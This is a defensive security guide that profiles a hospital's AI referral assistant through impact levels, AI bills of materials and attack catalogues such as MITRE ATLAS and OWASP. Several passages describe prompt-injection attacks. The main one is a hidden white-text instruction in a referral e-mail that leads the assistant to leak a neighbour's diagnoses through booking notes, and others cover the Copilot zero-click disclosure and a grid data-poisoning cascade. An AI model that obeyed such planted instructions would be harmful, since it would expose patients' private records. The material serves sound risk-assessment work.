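Agencies often reduce the three levels to one, calling a system high-impact if any of the three is high. This can make very different systems look alike. The power plant's system is high-impact because it has to keep electricity flowing correctly, while a police database of sensitive investigations, another of NIST's examples, is high-impact only because its contents must stay confidential. The profile should therefore keep all three levels.

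### The referral assistant's impact levels

Assessors can start from the provisional levels that Stine and colleagues suggest for each type of information in their catalogue. Its five health types are all rated low for confidentiality and availability. Integrity is moderate for access to care, public health and consumer safety, administration, and research and education. It is high for the delivery of care, because altered information can lead to wrong or late treatment and patients may die.

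Stine and colleagues assign medical information a low confidentiality level because disclosing it usually wouldn't do much to hinder the agency in providing care. They add that disclosing medical records protected by privacy law can have serious consequences, in which case the level may be moderate. This exception normally applies in a hospital, so an assessor who copied the levels from the summary table without reading the explanation would underrate the hospital's patient records. Stine and colleagues call the levels a first step and warn auditors not to use them as a definitive checklist.

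Suppose the assistant handles routine referrals and urgent ones, such as those for suspected cancer, while emergencies go straight to the emergency department. The hospital might then rate its information as follows.

| Information | Type in the catalogue | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records that the assistant looks up | Delivery of care | Low, raised to moderate | High | Low |
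| Referral e-mails and bookings | Access to care | Low, raised to moderate | Moderate, raised to high | Low, raised to moderate |
| Clinic names and opening hours | Treated as routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| The assistant as a whole | | Moderate | High | Moderate |

The integrity level of the bookings is the most important judgement in the table, because it makes the system's integrity level high regardless of the level given to patient records. If the assistant books a patient with suspected cancer into the wrong clinic, nobody may notice until she calls to ask why she has heard nothing, and the delay may be fatal. If the hospital took urgent referrals only by telephone, moderate might be enough for the bookings. The system's integrity level would then depend on the patient records, whose high level could be disputed because the assistant can read them but not change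 them.

An outage is less dangerous because the clerks notice it the same morning and can open the inbox and make the bookings by hand. The hospital still raises availability to moderate, because it has cut the number of clerks since it bought the assistant and those who remain can't get through a full day's referrals. The description of the software doesn't mention staffing. Staffing may also change, so an assessor who reviews the profile a year later should ask about it again.

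The assistant can't send e-mail, which makes it harder for an attacker to get records out. This doesn't lower the confidentiality level, because the likelihood of a disclosure belongs in the risk rating.

The hospital's shared login also needs an impact level. FIPS 199 treats passwords as system information, which needs the same protection as the most sensitive user information on the system. The booking office's password therefore needs the same levels of protection as the assistant, even though the password contains no medical information.

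Even a moderate confidentiality rating is too low for some patients' records. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft that would update the 2008 catalogue, gives the example of three lists with identical fields, such as name, address and phone number. One lists newsletter subscribers, another applicants for retirement benefits, and the third undercover police officers, so the harm from a leak differs greatly between them. If a hospital treats a protected witness, or a woman hiding from a violent former partner, disclosing that patient's record could get someone killed. Under the definitions in FIPS 199, the record's confidentiality is high. A system takes the highest value among the information it handles, so the assistant's confidentiality is also high if it can open the record. The hospital could rate the whole assistant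 high because of a few patients, or block it from opening their records. Blocking access is probably cheaper, and the assistant stays at moderate only if the hospital does so.

### When a system can act

FIPS 199, published in 2004, rates information, but an agent can do harm that those ratings don't reflect. Although NIST recognises that running programs need protection too, it assumes for simplicity that the highest-rated information already represents the worst case. This is reasonable for a database, where almost everything that can go wrong happens to the data. But an agent that reads public web pages about software updates and can restart any server in a hospital could shut down the operating theatres' computers in the middle of the day, even though its information would rate low for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

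An assessor can correct for this by identifying the most harmful action the system's permissions allow, and raising the levels if that action is worse than the table suggests. The power plant's managers made a similar adjustment. For the referral assistant, the worst action is probably to move, cancel or invent bookings for a large number of patients. That is an integrity failure, and integrity is already rated high, so the assistant's levels stay the same, but the levels for the agent that restarts servers would rise considerably.

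The definition of integrity causes a smaller difficulty. NIST quotes a US law that defines integrity as protection against "improper" changes, but then describes a loss of integrity as an "unauthorized" change. Suppose the assistant misreads a letter and books the wrong clinic, with no attacker involved. The booking is improper, but the hospital authorised the assistant to make bookings. The assessor should count the mistake as a loss of integrity, because the profile covers accidents as well as attacks and the patient waits just as long in either case.

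### What sector guidance adds

The impact levels are general, and guidance for particular sectors can show what they mean in practice. In April 2026, NIST announced plans for a guide to trustworthy AI for operators of critical infrastructure. NIST calls the guide a profile because it adapts NIST's general AI framework to one field, whereas the hospital's profile records a single system. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out the plan, which so far has no list of controls and no breakdown by sector.

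Sheh and Stanley's most useful idea for an assessor is that critical infrastructure contains both information technology, such as office systems, and operational technology, which monitors or controls physical equipment. Their examples range from software that monitors compliance to autonomous robots and vehicles. They note that infrastructure operators may need AI that is predictable and explainable, degrades gradually under strain, and fails safely. They also want the guide to allow for old equipment and sites that are far apart.

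How a system can fail safely depends on its function. The referral assistant fails safely if it stops making bookings, leaves the e-mails in the inbox and alerts a clerk. An infusion pump can't just stop, because a patient may depend on the drug it delivers. It may be safer for the pump to continue at the last rate a nurse set and sound an alarm, though for some drugs that would be dangerous too. The deployment block should therefore state what the system ought to do when it fails, because labels such as "health sector" and "high integrity" don't specify this.

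Ireland's assessment uses "sector" in yet another sense, because the public sector is defined by who owns or funds an organisation. NCSC-IE based it on a literature review, a survey and interviews with public bodies. It lists assets at risk, such as data, user accounts, AI agents and suppliers, and the main threats to each. This list is nearly the same for any organisation, and the differences between functions appear in the invented scenarios. In one, state-sponsored attackers tamper with a diagnostic tool during its development, and it then gives wrong diagnoses and leaks patient data. In another, a criminal takes over agents that process tax returns and uses them to issue fraudulent refunds in bulk. In a third, a disgruntled employee of a grid operator alters past consumption figures, so the AI distributes electricity wrongly and endangers technicians.

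These scenarios are a useful check on the consequence entry because NCSC-IE follows each one beyond the technical failure, though they don't show how often such events happen. After the diagnostic tool fails, patients sue, regulators investigate and the health service has to take the tool out of use. An assessor who had considered only the wrong diagnoses would have missed most of the harm to the organisation. Recovery may also be slower than expected. Few of the bodies that responded to the survey had monitoring designed for AI, so many of them may discover a failure later than their plans assume.

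In its 2025 guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to describe how an attack could harm several patients at once. The referral assistant is probably not a medical device, but the same question is useful for assessing it, because an attacker who controls the assistant can misdirect everyone whose referral arrives that day, whereas a careless clerk usually misdirects one patient at a time.

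Financial rules set tighter reporting deadlines. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a 2025 Commission regulation requires a bank to send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A hospital under NIS2 has 24 hours to give an early warning of a significant incident. A bank and a hospital would therefore face different deadlines after the same attack on the same assistant.

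### Failures that spread between sectors

All these methods treat each organisation as if it failed alone. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, instead examines how risks arise and move between systems. "Frontier AI" here means large general-purpose models and the agents that organisations build on them. Its example is a grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks normal but is unsafe. A tired human operator under time pressure accepts it. The operation strains neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same false information, which delays the repair.

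Thapa and colleagues describe four ways in which such a failure can spread:

- Infrastructures already depend on one another, and AI adds new links. For instance, a manipulated forecast of electricity demand can affect the equipment that protects the grid.
- Automated decisions can pass a failure on faster than people can investigate it.
- Organisations that share a model or a supplier can all suffer from a single compromise at the same time.
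- Automatic protection systems can make a disturbance worse when they react to one another or when an attacker exploits the way they decide.

The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Of the 226 sources Thapa and colleagues kept after screening, 157 concern new capabilities for attackers and defenders, and only 23 concern spread between systems. They call the evidence on spread sparse and point out that such cascades are hard to observe. They also warn that the counts reflect what researchers have published, not how often incidents occur, so the low number is no reason to think that cascades are rare.

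The shared-supplier mechanism is probably the easiest to take seriously, because it doesn't need an elaborate chain of events and Staufer and colleagues found that most agents run on the same few models. If the referral assistant's supplier has an outage, the hospital's clerks can go back to booking by hand. The hospital may also plan to send urgent patients to a neighbouring hospital if the clerks can't keep up, but that plan fails if the neighbour uses the same supplier and its clerks can't keep up either. A sector label won't show this shared dependence, even though both hospitals are in the health sector. The assessor has to ask what the hospital would fall back on and whether that depends on the same supplier.

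### Is sector worth recording?

An assessor who knew only a deployment's sector would often misjudge its consequence, so a critic could argue that the profile should leave sector out. A chatbot that tells visitors where to park and the controller of an infusion pump both belong to the health sector, but the chatbot can at worst send someone to the wrong car park, while the controller can kill a patient. The catalogue of information types by Stine and colleagues supports this criticism. In disaster management, it rates emergency response high for integrity and availability, but disaster planning low for both. In transport, the provisional levels for ground, water and air are low throughout, but space operations are rated high for integrity and availability.

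Sector determines only some of the law that applies to a deployment, although the usual argument for classifying by sector is that it determines the law, the regulator and how long a system can be out of service. NIS2 applies to a hospital because it is a hospital, and a bank has its own rules and supervisors. But the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to personal data in every industry, and Annex III applies according to how a system is used. An assessor who considered only sector would therefore miss important duties.

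The claim about downtime is weaker. According to Stine and colleagues, most health care processes can tolerate reasonable delays, but responses to urgent threats to patients' health cannot. The parking chatbot can be down for a week, but the pump controller perhaps for only a few seconds. Tolerable downtime depends on what the system does and whether people can do the job without it, so the assessor should determine it from the function.

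The profile should still include the industry, because it takes one word to record and helps assessors find the regulator and the reporting deadlines. But it shouldn't influence the impact levels. If the hospital's two assessors follow this rule, they can agree on "health" at once and spend their time on what happens to a patient whose booking is wrong.

| Question | Entry for the referral assistant |
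|---|---|
| What industry is the organisation in? | Hospital care; in the EU, the health sector under NIS2 |
| What does the system do there? | Reads referrals, looks up patient records and books the requested appointments; it does not refuse referrals or triage emergencies |
| Is this use in Annex III of the AI Act? | Probably not; check again if the assistant begins to refuse or rank referrals |
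| How bad would a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability be? | Moderate, high and moderate, provided that the records of patients in danger stay out of its reach |
| What is the most harmful thing it could do? | Move, cancel or invent bookings for many patients at once |
| How long can the hospital manage without it? | One working day, with clerks booking urgent referrals first |
| What should it do when it fails? | Stop booking, leave the e-mails in the inbox and alert a clerk |
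| What is the fallback, and does it share a supplier? | Booking by hand, which does not; a neighbouring hospital, whose supplier is unknown |

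## Recording models, data, tools and permissions

The components block of the profile names the system's parts and records what each may do, because two systems of the same type can carry different risks. For example, one assistant can only read a medical consultant's calendar, while another can also send mail from her address. Both are single agents in NIST's list, and they may run on the same model from the same supplier. If a stranger hides an instruction in a meeting invitation, the first assistant can at worst give the consultant a wrong answer, but the second can send the stranger her diary, including patients' names.

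### The software bill of materials and what AI adds

Software suppliers already produce software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are nested inventories of the components in a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to manufacturing. The current guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), comes from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 17 partner organisations. It has 17 fields. Eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and the method used to calculate the hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself, such as who wrote it and when.

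An SBOM is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used software component. An organisation can search its SBOMs and rule out every program that doesn't contain the component. This works only if the SBOMs are complete, because the search would wrongly rule out a program whose SBOM omits the component.

An AI system is also software, so it needs an ordinary SBOM. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the parts that are particular to AI:

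- The model, with its name, version and producer, and either a hash of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the address at which a supplier runs it.
- The data on which somebody trained or fine-tuned the model, and the data it retrieves while it works.
- The system instructions, a standing text that tells the model what its job is.
- Any guard models, which check what goes into or comes out of the main model.
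- The tools that the model can call, and the servers that provide them.

Some of these parts are easy to miss. System instructions can change an assistant's behaviour as much as new code would, but they aren't part of any software package, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out. A program that builds an SBOM by scanning packages won't find them.

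### CycloneDX and SPDX

The two widely used formats, CycloneDX from the software-security foundation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, can both describe AI. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7, which covers machine learning models and online services as well as software. SPDX 3 has an "AI profile", which here means a set of fields for one subject, not a record of one system. SPDX 3 is also a draft international standard at ISO/IEC.

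| What it records | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3 AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A component of the type "machine-learning-model", with a name and version | An "AI package", with a required supplier, version, purpose and release time |
| Origin | A "pedigree" that lists the models it descends from | Relationships to other elements, and a required download location |
| Design | Training approach, task and architecture, in a model card | Model type, settings used in training, and information about the training |
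| Training data | Datasets, in the model card | A separate dataset profile |
| Performance | Evaluation results, in the model card | Metrics and decision thresholds |
| Risk | Limitations and ethical considerations, in the model card | A safety risk assessment |
| Autonomy | No dedicated field | One field, which does not grade autonomy by level |
| Licence | Optional | Required |
| Tool permissions | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

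A model's pedigree matters for security because the model can inherit a backdoor from an earlier one. In an example from CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, the record of a text-to-speech model names the earlier model it was built on and links to the earlier model's card. If researchers find a backdoor in the earlier model, an assessor with such records can find the models built on it.

The formats differ most in what they require. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires the format's name and version at the top of a file, but even a serial number is optional, so a CycloneDX file can be valid and almost empty. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists five facts that an AI package must include, including the download location, and SPDX's *AI* adds a licence. An SPDX file for the referral assistant's model would therefore need a download location, even though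 the hospital can't download the model.

The software for producing the files also differs between formats. In *AIGen*, Pepe (2026) says few tools generate the SPDX 3 AI profile automatically and presents a new one. SPDX is still growing, and a 2026 conference talk, *What is new in SPDX 3.1*, announced profiles for hardware, services, supply chains and operations. A hospital probably doesn't need to choose between the formats, because CISA recommends that organisations accept any widely used, machine-readable format.

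### Minimum elements for AI

Producers can skip most of the fields in a bill of materials format, so governments have begun to publish lists of what a bill of materials should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the main list for AI in May 2026, about a year after a paper on the general idea. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters, which cover the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

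*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. The French agency ANSSI expects the list to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). CISA's guidance of July 2026 adds no elements for AI and refers readers to the G7 list. It also points to national documents, including India's technical guidelines on bills of materials and Germany's technical requirements for SBOMs.

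In the policy memo *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a list with no mandatory elements can't serve as a minimum. They also find some elements too open-ended for organisations to fill in consistently. For example, the G7 group's illustrations of "security controls" include encryption, physical controls and filters against prompt injection, so two assessors could both complete that element correctly with answers that have nothing in common. Friedman and Leiserson propose a smaller foundation for models and datasets, made up mostly of names, versions, suppliers, licences and hashes. They leave out security controls and intended uses until people agree on a vocabulary for them.

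Their shorter list would produce more consistent records, but the assessor would learn where the model came from and little about what it can do to the hospital. The G7 list doesn't help much with the model's possible effects either, because it has no element for system instructions or tool permissions, and the tools a system uses appear only in its examples of system components and infrastructure software. The group considered an element for autonomy but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently.

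### What the formats record poorly

An SBOM records dependence. CISA defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component is necessary for the operation of another. A security assessor also needs to know about authority, and most of what she needs has no regular place in either format:

- The permissions of a tool. An SBOM can show that the referral assistant needs the booking tool, but not whether the tool can cancel appointments as well as create them.
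- The identity the agent uses. The booking office's shared account is not a piece of software, so a list of software won't include it.
- The inputs that strangers control. The G7 list has an element for data flow, in which the hospital could record that referral e-mails reach the model. Nothing prompts it to add that anyone can write them.
- The calls that each component may make. If the hospital added a second agent, the assessor would need to know whether it could order the referral assistant to make a booking.

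Several proposals from 2026 add such fields. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a separate file that refers to existing bills of materials and adds the agent's autonomy, tool permissions, credentials, approvals, trusted inputs and rules for delegating work. The file can store a hash of confidential system instructions instead of the text, so that readers can detect changes without seeing the instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sketches a tool-server entry that lists permissions, such as reading one folder and writing to another.

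*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes recording how a tool server presents itself to the agent, including its tools' descriptions and high-risk parameters and any approval step. The record also marks each tool as a source of data or a sink, a place where data can go. An assessor could use these marks to spot tools that are dangerous in combination. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) covers skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. It records each skill's permissions and dependencies in a CycloneDX-compatible file so that an organisation's existing vulnerability software can read it.

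The evidence for these extensions is thin. Dutta and Moharir compared formats on 16 capabilities and credited their own with 14, an ordinary SBOM with 1 and an AIBOM with 1.5. They chose the capabilities themselves, so the score mainly shows that the new format covers what they designed it to cover. More usefully, they were able to describe 13 real open-source agents with it, and the form's sections were on average more than 75 per cent complete for each kind of agent.

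They also made 33 deliberate changes to these records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified the kind of change every time. The test only covered changes to the records, so it doesn't show that anyone would notice an unrecorded change to a running agent.

A recorded permission may also be wrong from the start. The supplier of a booking tool might declare that the tool creates appointments, while the account it uses can also delete them. The assessor should therefore copy permissions from the system that enforces them, in this case the settings of the appointment book, and check the tool's own description against them. Friedman and Leiserson point out that even an accurate list of components can't capture what a system was doing at a given moment when its agents are created for one task, receive authority from another agent and disappear when they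 finish. The referral assistant is simpler because it is one agent with a fixed set of tools.

### How complete the records are

The largest measurement so far covers publicly downloadable models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with nearly three million models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP program to generate a CycloneDX file from each model's public documentation. Because the publishers did not write these files themselves, the study measures how much information a program can extract from the publishers' documentation.

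The same program scores each file out of 100:

score = P × Σ wᵢ × (fields present in category i ÷ all fields in category i)

The weights w are 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic facts about the component, 30 for the model card, and 10 for links to other sources. P reduces the score when too many important fields are missing. The average score was 54.3, only 7.7 points above the lowest score of 46.6, and the highest was only 68.7. A file with the lowest observed result in every category would still score 46.6 after a 5 per cent penalty, so an average of 54.3 does not mean that the typical record is half complete.

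The individual fields give a clearer picture.

| Information | Share of the 97,940 files |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost every file has something in the description field, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 contain more than a placeholder. A buyer who checks only whether the field is filled in would not notice the placeholders.

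The program probably caused some of the gaps. Fields such as intended use and autonomy were empty in every file, and it is hard to believe that none of the nearly 100,000 models came with a statement of its intended use. The autonomy field also has an SPDX name, although the program writes CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear. They inspected 100 files to confirm that they had recorded the scores correctly, not to check whether the program had interpreted the documentation correctly. The percentages probably understate what publishers disclose, but they are a fair guide to what a hospital would get if it ran the same program on a popular open model.

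Gaps also tend to occur together. Among files for models with both a linked research paper and a declared dataset, 49 per cent listed technical limitations, compared with 7 per cent for models with neither. An assessor who finds no paper and no dataset will probably have to ask about most other things too.

### When the supplier hosts the model

The hospital can't run such a program on the referral assistant's model, because the weights are on the supplier's computers. It has access only to an endpoint, the named address to which the assistant sends text, and the supplier can change the model behind that name. Comparing hashes is the usual way to detect such a change, but the hospital can't compute the hash of a file on the supplier's server, even if the supplier publishes a hash to compare it with. The G7 group tells anyone who writes a bill of materials without access to the model file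 to enter the hash as unknown.

Friedman and Leiserson report that many of the largest suppliers treat their training data and the ancestry of their models as trade secrets, so this information is often unavailable for the most widely used models. They would still keep the fields for it and enter "unknown", partly because a visible gap puts some pressure on suppliers.

CISA asks the author of an SBOM to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. This works well when the supplier is the author. When the hospital writes the record, "unknown" can mean that the supplier refused to answer or that nobody at the hospital asked. The record should state which, because if nobody asked, an e-mail might get the answer.

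A supplier that would refuse to share its full training data may still answer a narrow question about it. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a customer ask for a formal statement, or an outside assessment, that the data met a particular requirement. The hospital could ask whether the supplier had fine-tuned the model on other hospitals' letters. It would have to take the supplier's word, so a statement would be weaker evidence than a hash it could check. However, a false statement could put the supplier in breach of contract.

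Hosted software also changes often. CISA warns that producing a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer, and mentions automatic snapshots as one way to keep up. The hospital can reasonably start with a dated record that states what information is missing.

### The referral assistant's component record

The record below covers the AI parts and what they connect to. The ordinary software around them needs its own SBOM, which the hospital should request from the software's supplier.

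The record lists the assistant's own booking notes as untrusted because the assistant may have copied a stranger's words into them. The shared account can send e-mail, but the assistant can't because its mail tool has no function for sending. If somebody added that function, the assistant could send patient data out of the hospital without a new permission or an administrator's approval. The record therefore lists the tool and the account separately.

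| Component | Entry | Can the hospital fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's language model, identified by its endpoint name | Yes |
| Exact model version and hash of the weights | Unknown; the supplier does not publish them | **No** |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Unknown; the supplier declined to answer | **No** |
| System instructions | The hospital's own text, with a version number and hash; any text the supplier adds is unknown | **Only its own part** |
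| Guard model | None at the hospital; not yet asked of the supplier | **Only its own part** |
| Data it retrieves | Patient records, except those of patients in danger; notes in earlier bookings | Yes |
| Untrusted inputs | Referral e-mails, outside letters in patient records, and its own earlier notes | Yes |
| Mail tool | Reads the referral inbox; has no function for sending | Yes |
| Records tool | Looks up patient records; cannot change them | Yes |
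| Booking tool | Creates, moves and cancels bookings and writes notes, without a person's approval | Yes |
| Tool server | One server in the hospital, which runs all three tools | Yes |
| Account | The booking office's shared account, which can also send e-mail | Yes |
| Permitted calls | The model may call all three tools; no other agent may call the assistant | Yes |

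## Catalogues of attacks and failures

The hospital now knows that strangers' words reach its assistant's model, and that the assistant can change the appointment book without anyone's approval. The failure block of the profile lists what could go wrong as a result. To fill it in, the assessor can draw on the public catalogues of flaws and attacks that security specialists keep, several of which now cover AI. Most catalogues number their entries, so two assessors can use the same number to show they mean the same thing. If one wrote "data theft" and the other "prompt attack", a reader couldn't tell whether they meant the same event.

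Some catalogues list mistakes in software, and others list the actions of attackers. An assessor who uses several can easily record the same danger more than once, or record its cause and wrongly believe that she has covered its consequences.

### One event, five kinds of entry

Suppose a man poses as a family doctor and refers himself to the hospital's skin clinic by e-mail. In white text on a white background, he hides an instruction telling the assistant to look up his neighbour's record and copy her diagnoses into the note on his booking. The appointment book prints these notes on the confirmation letter, so the man receives the diagnoses by post. The assessor at first assumes that the diagnoses stay inside the hospital because the assistant can't send e-mail, and she learns about the letter only when she asks a clerk where the notes go.

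| Kind of entry | What it describes | Entry for this event |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness (CWE) | A type of mistake that can occur in any product | CWE-1427, prompts that mix outside text with instructions |
| Vulnerability (CVE) | One flaw in one product | None for the referral assistant |
| Attack technique (ATLAS) | Something an attacker does | AML.T0093, AML.T0051.001, AML.T0085.001 and AML.T0086 |
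| Application risk (OWASP) | A broad class of problem | LLM01, Prompt Injection, and LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Harm | What happens to somebody | A patient's diagnoses reach her neighbour |

CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a list of mistakes in design and code. Entry 1427 covers software that builds prompts from outside text without making sure the model can distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. The entry applies to the referral assistant even if nobody ever attacks the assistant. It is most useful to the developers of such software, who can fix the mistake.

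CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns numbers to flaws in particular products. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, after researchers at Aim Security showed that an e-mail could make Copilot disclose data without the recipient clicking on anything. The hospital's case is similar, but that number applies only to Copilot. The hospital combined a model, three tools and an appointment book that prints notes, and a flaw in one customer's arrangement of parts will probably never get a number. A search for the referral assistant finds nothing, but this is weak evidence of safety because such flaws are rarely listed.

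ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. An attack usually has several steps, so one event matches several entries. Here the man gets his text into the hospital through the referral inbox (AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application). The model follows it (AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection). The assistant calls its records tool on his behalf (AML.T0085.001), then sends the diagnoses out through the booking tool (AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation). MITRE's description of the last technique covers e-mail and also data encoded in a document or customer record that the agent modifies, so an assessor who reads the entry would think to ask about the notes.

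OWASP publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models and, since December 2025, another ten for agents. Both lists are short enough for a manager to read in full. On the agents' list, the event belongs under Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), because the man has replaced the assistant's task with his own. However, each entry is broad. LLM01, on the applications list, includes both a user who types a forbidden request and a stranger who hides one in a letter, although the hospital would defend against the two quite differently.

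Harms have no comparable numbering system in general use. ATLAS lists a few, such as User Harm (AML.T0048.003), among its techniques, although a harm isn't something an attacker does. That label is too vague to be much use to the hospital, so the profile should describe the harm in words, next to the impact level the hospital has already assigned to a loss of confidentiality.

### What an ATLAS record contains

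MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file, which is a better basis for a profile than the summaries on security companies' websites because anyone can count its contents. The July 2026 file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques (narrower versions of a technique), for a total of 178 records. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so the total will have changed since.

The table sets two of these records side by side.

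| Field | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Valid Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0086 | AML.T0012 |
| System type | Agentic AI | Enterprise |
| Maturity | Realized | Realized |
| Link to ATT&CK | None | T1078 |
| Created | 30 September 2025 | 24 January 2022 |
| Last changed | 27 May 2026 | 27 May 2026 |

Each record also has a description, and a small minority list references to research or incidents. A sub-technique's identifier is its parent's identifier followed by a dot and three digits, so AML.T0051.001 is a sub-technique of AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection.

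The system type can be Enterprise, Predictive AI, Generative AI or Agentic AI, and one record may have several types. Enterprise covers techniques that work against an organisation's ordinary accounts, websites and staff. In Valid Accounts, for instance, the attacker logs in with somebody's real password.

ATT&CK is MITRE's older and larger catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. Many security teams label their alerts with ATT&CK technique IDs, so they can use links from ATLAS to ATT&CK to see when an attack on an AI system involves a technique they already know how to detect.

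MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September release note that introduced the maturity field, defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means somebody has shown it working against a real AI system, for example in an authorised test, and Realized means an actual attacker has used it. Of the 178 records, 18 are Feasible, 92 Demonstrated and 68 Realized.

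Techniques also belong to tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration. ATLAS has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. A technique's record has no field for its tactic, so the easiest place to look up the tactic is the matrix on MITRE's website, which arranges techniques in columns by tactic.

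### From 178 records to a list for one system

The MITRE ATLAS matrix recently gained a maturity filter, which should help users separate emerging threats from mature ones, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). An assessor might hope to select "Agentic AI" and a maturity level, then copy the result into her profile.

Filtering by system type alone still leaves a long list. Selecting Agentic AI keeps 119 of the 178 records. Only 27 of these apply to agents alone, because every record for generative AI also carries the agentic label, as do most of those for predictive AI. The selection also omits Valid Accounts, which the hospital needs to consider when its assistant shares a login with a whole office. If the assessor adds the Enterprise records, the list grows to 169. The nine records still excluded apply only to predictive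 AI, and eight of them can sensibly be left out, such as methods for altering an image until a classifier mislabels it.

The ninth omission looks like a labelling mistake. The record for Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001) describes how an attacker reuses a stolen browser login to read chat histories or open an agent's control panel. But MITRE has labelled it Predictive AI, so neither filter would show it to a hospital that uses an agent.

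Filtering by maturity carries a greater risk. Of the 119 agentic records, 14 are Feasible, 63 Demonstrated and 42 Realized. An assessor might keep only the Realized records because real attackers have used those techniques. She would then lose indirect prompt injection, which is only Demonstrated, although its parent technique is Realized. Of the four techniques in the skin-clinic attack, she would keep only the last, which explains how the diagnoses got out, and would have no record explaining how the instruction got in.

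Maturity also depends on how narrowly MITRE defines a record. MITRE rates placing malicious text in a store from which a model retrieves documents (AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning) as Demonstrated, but rates placing it in a data source that an agent reads through a tool (AML.T0099) as Feasible. These are nearly the same attack for the hospital, whose assistant uses a tool to read outside letters in patient records. The assessor should therefore use maturity to decide which records to examine first, not to exclude any.

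The answers in the other three blocks narrow the list much further. The assistant doesn't browse the web, which rules out AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), where a web page tricks an agent into clicking or copying something. It also can't run commands on a computer, so an attacker can't use it as a local agent to take over a machine completely (AML.T0112.000). The hospital can also set aside the attacker's preparations, such as renting servers or reading research papers, because they happen where it can't see them and don't depend on how it has built the assistant.

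After these steps, the hospital's assessors keep 12 records, only four of which are Realized. Another pair of assessors might keep 10 or 15, because whether a technique could be used at the hospital remains a judgement, but they would be disagreeing about a dozen named techniques and the facts that make each one possible.

An attacker needs a whole sequence of techniques, so a list of separate ones doesn't show which matter most. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE's researchers studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that completes tasks without continuous supervision. They mapped the incidents to ATLAS, drew the order of the steps and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. The hospital can do the same analysis on paper. Most of its 12 techniques need the model to obey a stranger's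 text first, but an attacker who steals the office's password skips that step. He could still cancel bookings even if the hospital blocked every hidden instruction.

### Telling neighbouring entries apart

Detailed catalogues create a problem that short ones avoid, namely several entries for what looks like one thing. Four ATLAS records could cover a malicious instruction that an agent reads while it works:

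- If the attacker submitted the text through something open to the public, such as a mailbox or a help desk, it is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093).
- If he planted it in a data source that the agent's tool treats as a source of information, it is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099).
- If the agent fetched it from the attacker's own website, it may be Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078).
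- If the tool itself is malicious and altered its answer, it is AI Agent Tool Poisoning by Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002).

MITRE explains these distinctions in its entry for AML.T0099 and accepts that an attack can fit both AML.T0099 and AML.T0093. An attack carried in a letter from another clinic fits both if a clerk files the letter in a patient's record, because the letter arrives through a public mailbox and is later stored in a database that the hospital controls.

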